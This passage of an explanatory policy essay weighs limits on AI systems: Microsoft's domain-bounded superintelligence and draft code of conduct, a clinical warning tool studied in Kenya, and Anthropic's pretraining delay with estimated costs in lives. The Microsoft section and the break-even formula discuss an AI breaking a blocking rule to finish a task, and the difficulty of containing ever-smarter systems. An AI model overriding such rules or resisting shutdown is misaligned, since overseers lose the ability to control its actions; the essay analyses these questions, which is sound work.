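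Like other temporary caps, this one might outlast its purpose. Customers could get used to AIs that never bring up anyone else's interests, and developers might be reluctant to change a design that sells. MacAskill and Davidson aren't convinced the delay is worthwhile, because they doubt that the drives add much risk if companies take the other precautions.

Owen Cotton-Barratt asked whether a company should add the drives on its own if customers preferred AIs without them, since this might impose values on customers and send them to a competitor. He suggested that governments could require such drives or tax AIs according to how prosocial they are. Davidson replied that he meant society should set the expectation, and agreed that one company acting alone could be a bad idea. The mining company has an obvious reason to choose an AI that doesn't mention the wells, so a voluntary standard would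 probably be least effective in cases like this, where it is most needed.

### Microsoft's bounded superintelligence

Microsoft proposes to limit an AI's field of work. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, announced a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that solve particular problems, mostly within one domain, with real restrictions on their autonomy. Suleyman would put avoiding harm before speeding up progress. His proposal combines a mandate cap, since the developer chooses the field, with a limit on what the AI is able to do.

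He expects to keep almost all the benefits of AI this way, and gives three examples:

- Everyone who wants one would have a cheap AI companion to help them learn, get things done and feel supported.
- Medical superintelligence would arrive within a few years and make expert diagnosis available everywhere.
- AI would help to provide cheap and abundant renewable energy, including storage, before 2040.

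His best case is medicine, where he reports that a Microsoft system solved 85% of a set of diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20% at most and ordered more expensive tests. These are unusually hard written cases with known answers, so the score doesn't show how many more patients would recover. But it does support the claim that an AI can be extremely useful to a doctor without wide powers.

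The other two examples are harder to confine to one domain. A companion that helps people with their studies, work and worries would have to know about almost everything, and the energy plans run from batteries and fusion to supply chains. If "one domain" can be that broad, little good is lost by keeping an AI within it, but the limit may not provide much safety either. Most of the safety would then have to come from limits on autonomy. An AI that knew a lot about fusion but could only write reports would be easier to control than one that ran power stations.

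Suleyman concedes that containing AI is an unsolved problem. He says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people can guarantee the safety of a system that keeps getting smarter. He adds that every developer would have to keep such systems under control forever. He also admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely than his. One company's restraint can't fix that, so he calls for companies and governments to coordinate.

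Microsoft followed this with a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The 37-page draft should guide the development of models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company asked for comments on the draft and that the draft bans certain actions outright. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it.

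The ministry's break-even formula shows why a developer might accept those failures. Suppose finishing a blocked task is worth $100, and breaking the rule that blocks it costs $50,000 if it goes wrong. Breaking the rule is worthwhile only if the risk is below 100 / 50,100, or about 0.2%. An AI would rarely know the risk that precisely. The ministry also may not lose the full $100 if the AI explains what stopped it and somebody with authority removes the obstacle. Following the rule would prevent far more good in an emergency when nobody was available to answer, but developers could prepare for that by deciding beforehand what the AI may do.

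### What an AI that only gives warnings can achieve

A study from Kenya gives some idea of how much good a limited assistant can do. Clinicians at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, used a tool called AI Consult that checks their decisions during a visit and warns them of likely mistakes. The clinician decides what to do about each warning. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Independent doctors then looked for errors in a sample of the records.

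Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimate that using it throughout Penda alone would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. OpenAI took part in the study and had an interest in a good result because the tool used its model.

The effect on patients' health is less clear. Among patients who answered a follow-up question, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The tool may still have helped them, but most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, which leaves little room for improvement. A trial would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar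 results.

A critic of caps might cite the 84% of diagnostic errors that remained. Some errors remain because the AI misses them, and others because clinicians ignore its warnings. The study can't show how many an AI with more authority would have prevented, because the AI didn't make the decisions itself for any group of patients.

If the tool detects half of all errors and clinicians correct a third of those, it prevents about 17% of errors, close to what the study found. Persuading clinicians to act on two-thirds of the warnings would double the benefit without giving the AI any new powers. Korom and colleagues say their results depended on designing the tool to fit how clinicians worked and actively encouraging them to use it. Letting the AI overrule clinicians might prevent even more errors, but it would also remove their check on the AI's mistakes.

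### Slowing down the next model

Anthropic has recently limited how fast it develops models. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January isn't good enough. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models.

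Amodei doesn't claim that these temporary rate caps have no downside. In an essay two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalled that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He argued that failing to build AI deprives people of its benefits, and that building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, since developers can change the odds by how they build it. In terms of the break-even formula, he is giving up a little of the gain to lower the probability of failure.

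The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates from its model that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because other research at the company continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The waiting period matters more if companies apply it to every new model. Amodei wants a law that would set it at 60 to 90 days, and Lifland expects that to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months.

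Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays add up from one AI model to the next, but researchers can keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates depend on the same model of AI progress, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation.

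Several critics think these limits are much too weak. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

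The estimates cover when dangerous capabilities and superintelligence will arrive, not when cures will, so they can give only a rough upper limit on the lives lost to delayed benefits. This limit assumes that the benefits are delayed by the same number of days and would have prevented all of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day. The last column shows how much each measure would have to lower the risk of everyone dying to save as many lives as are lost to the delay.

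| Measure | Estimated delay | Deaths during the delay | Fall in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 340,000–510,000 | 0.004–0.006 |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | 6.3 million | 0.08 |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 |

If the risk is 20%, even the 60-day wait does more good than harm if it removes a little over 1% of that risk. Delay probably does much less harm than the table suggests, because new drugs would still need clinical trials. Given these figures, people who consider only the interests of those now alive could support all three measures, if they expect companies to use the time well.

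A delay could also raise the risk by letting a less careful company take the lead. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on LessWrong gave illustrative figures: things might have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI and 60% if somebody else does. Suppose a delay raises the first figure to 82%. The delay is then worthwhile only if the chance that it loses Anthropic the lead is below 2/22, or about 9%. A single delay of a few days would hardly change who is ahead, but delaying every model might if only one company did it. Legally requiring all American companies to wait would remove much of that danger, though not competition from abroad.

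Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. Investors therefore don't seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company much, but a share price is a poor measure of what patients or other users lose.

Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that some launches have been delayed. A clinic waiting for a better diagnostic assistant can keep using an older model or buy one from a competitor. How much its patients lose depends on how much better the new model would have been at diagnosing them.
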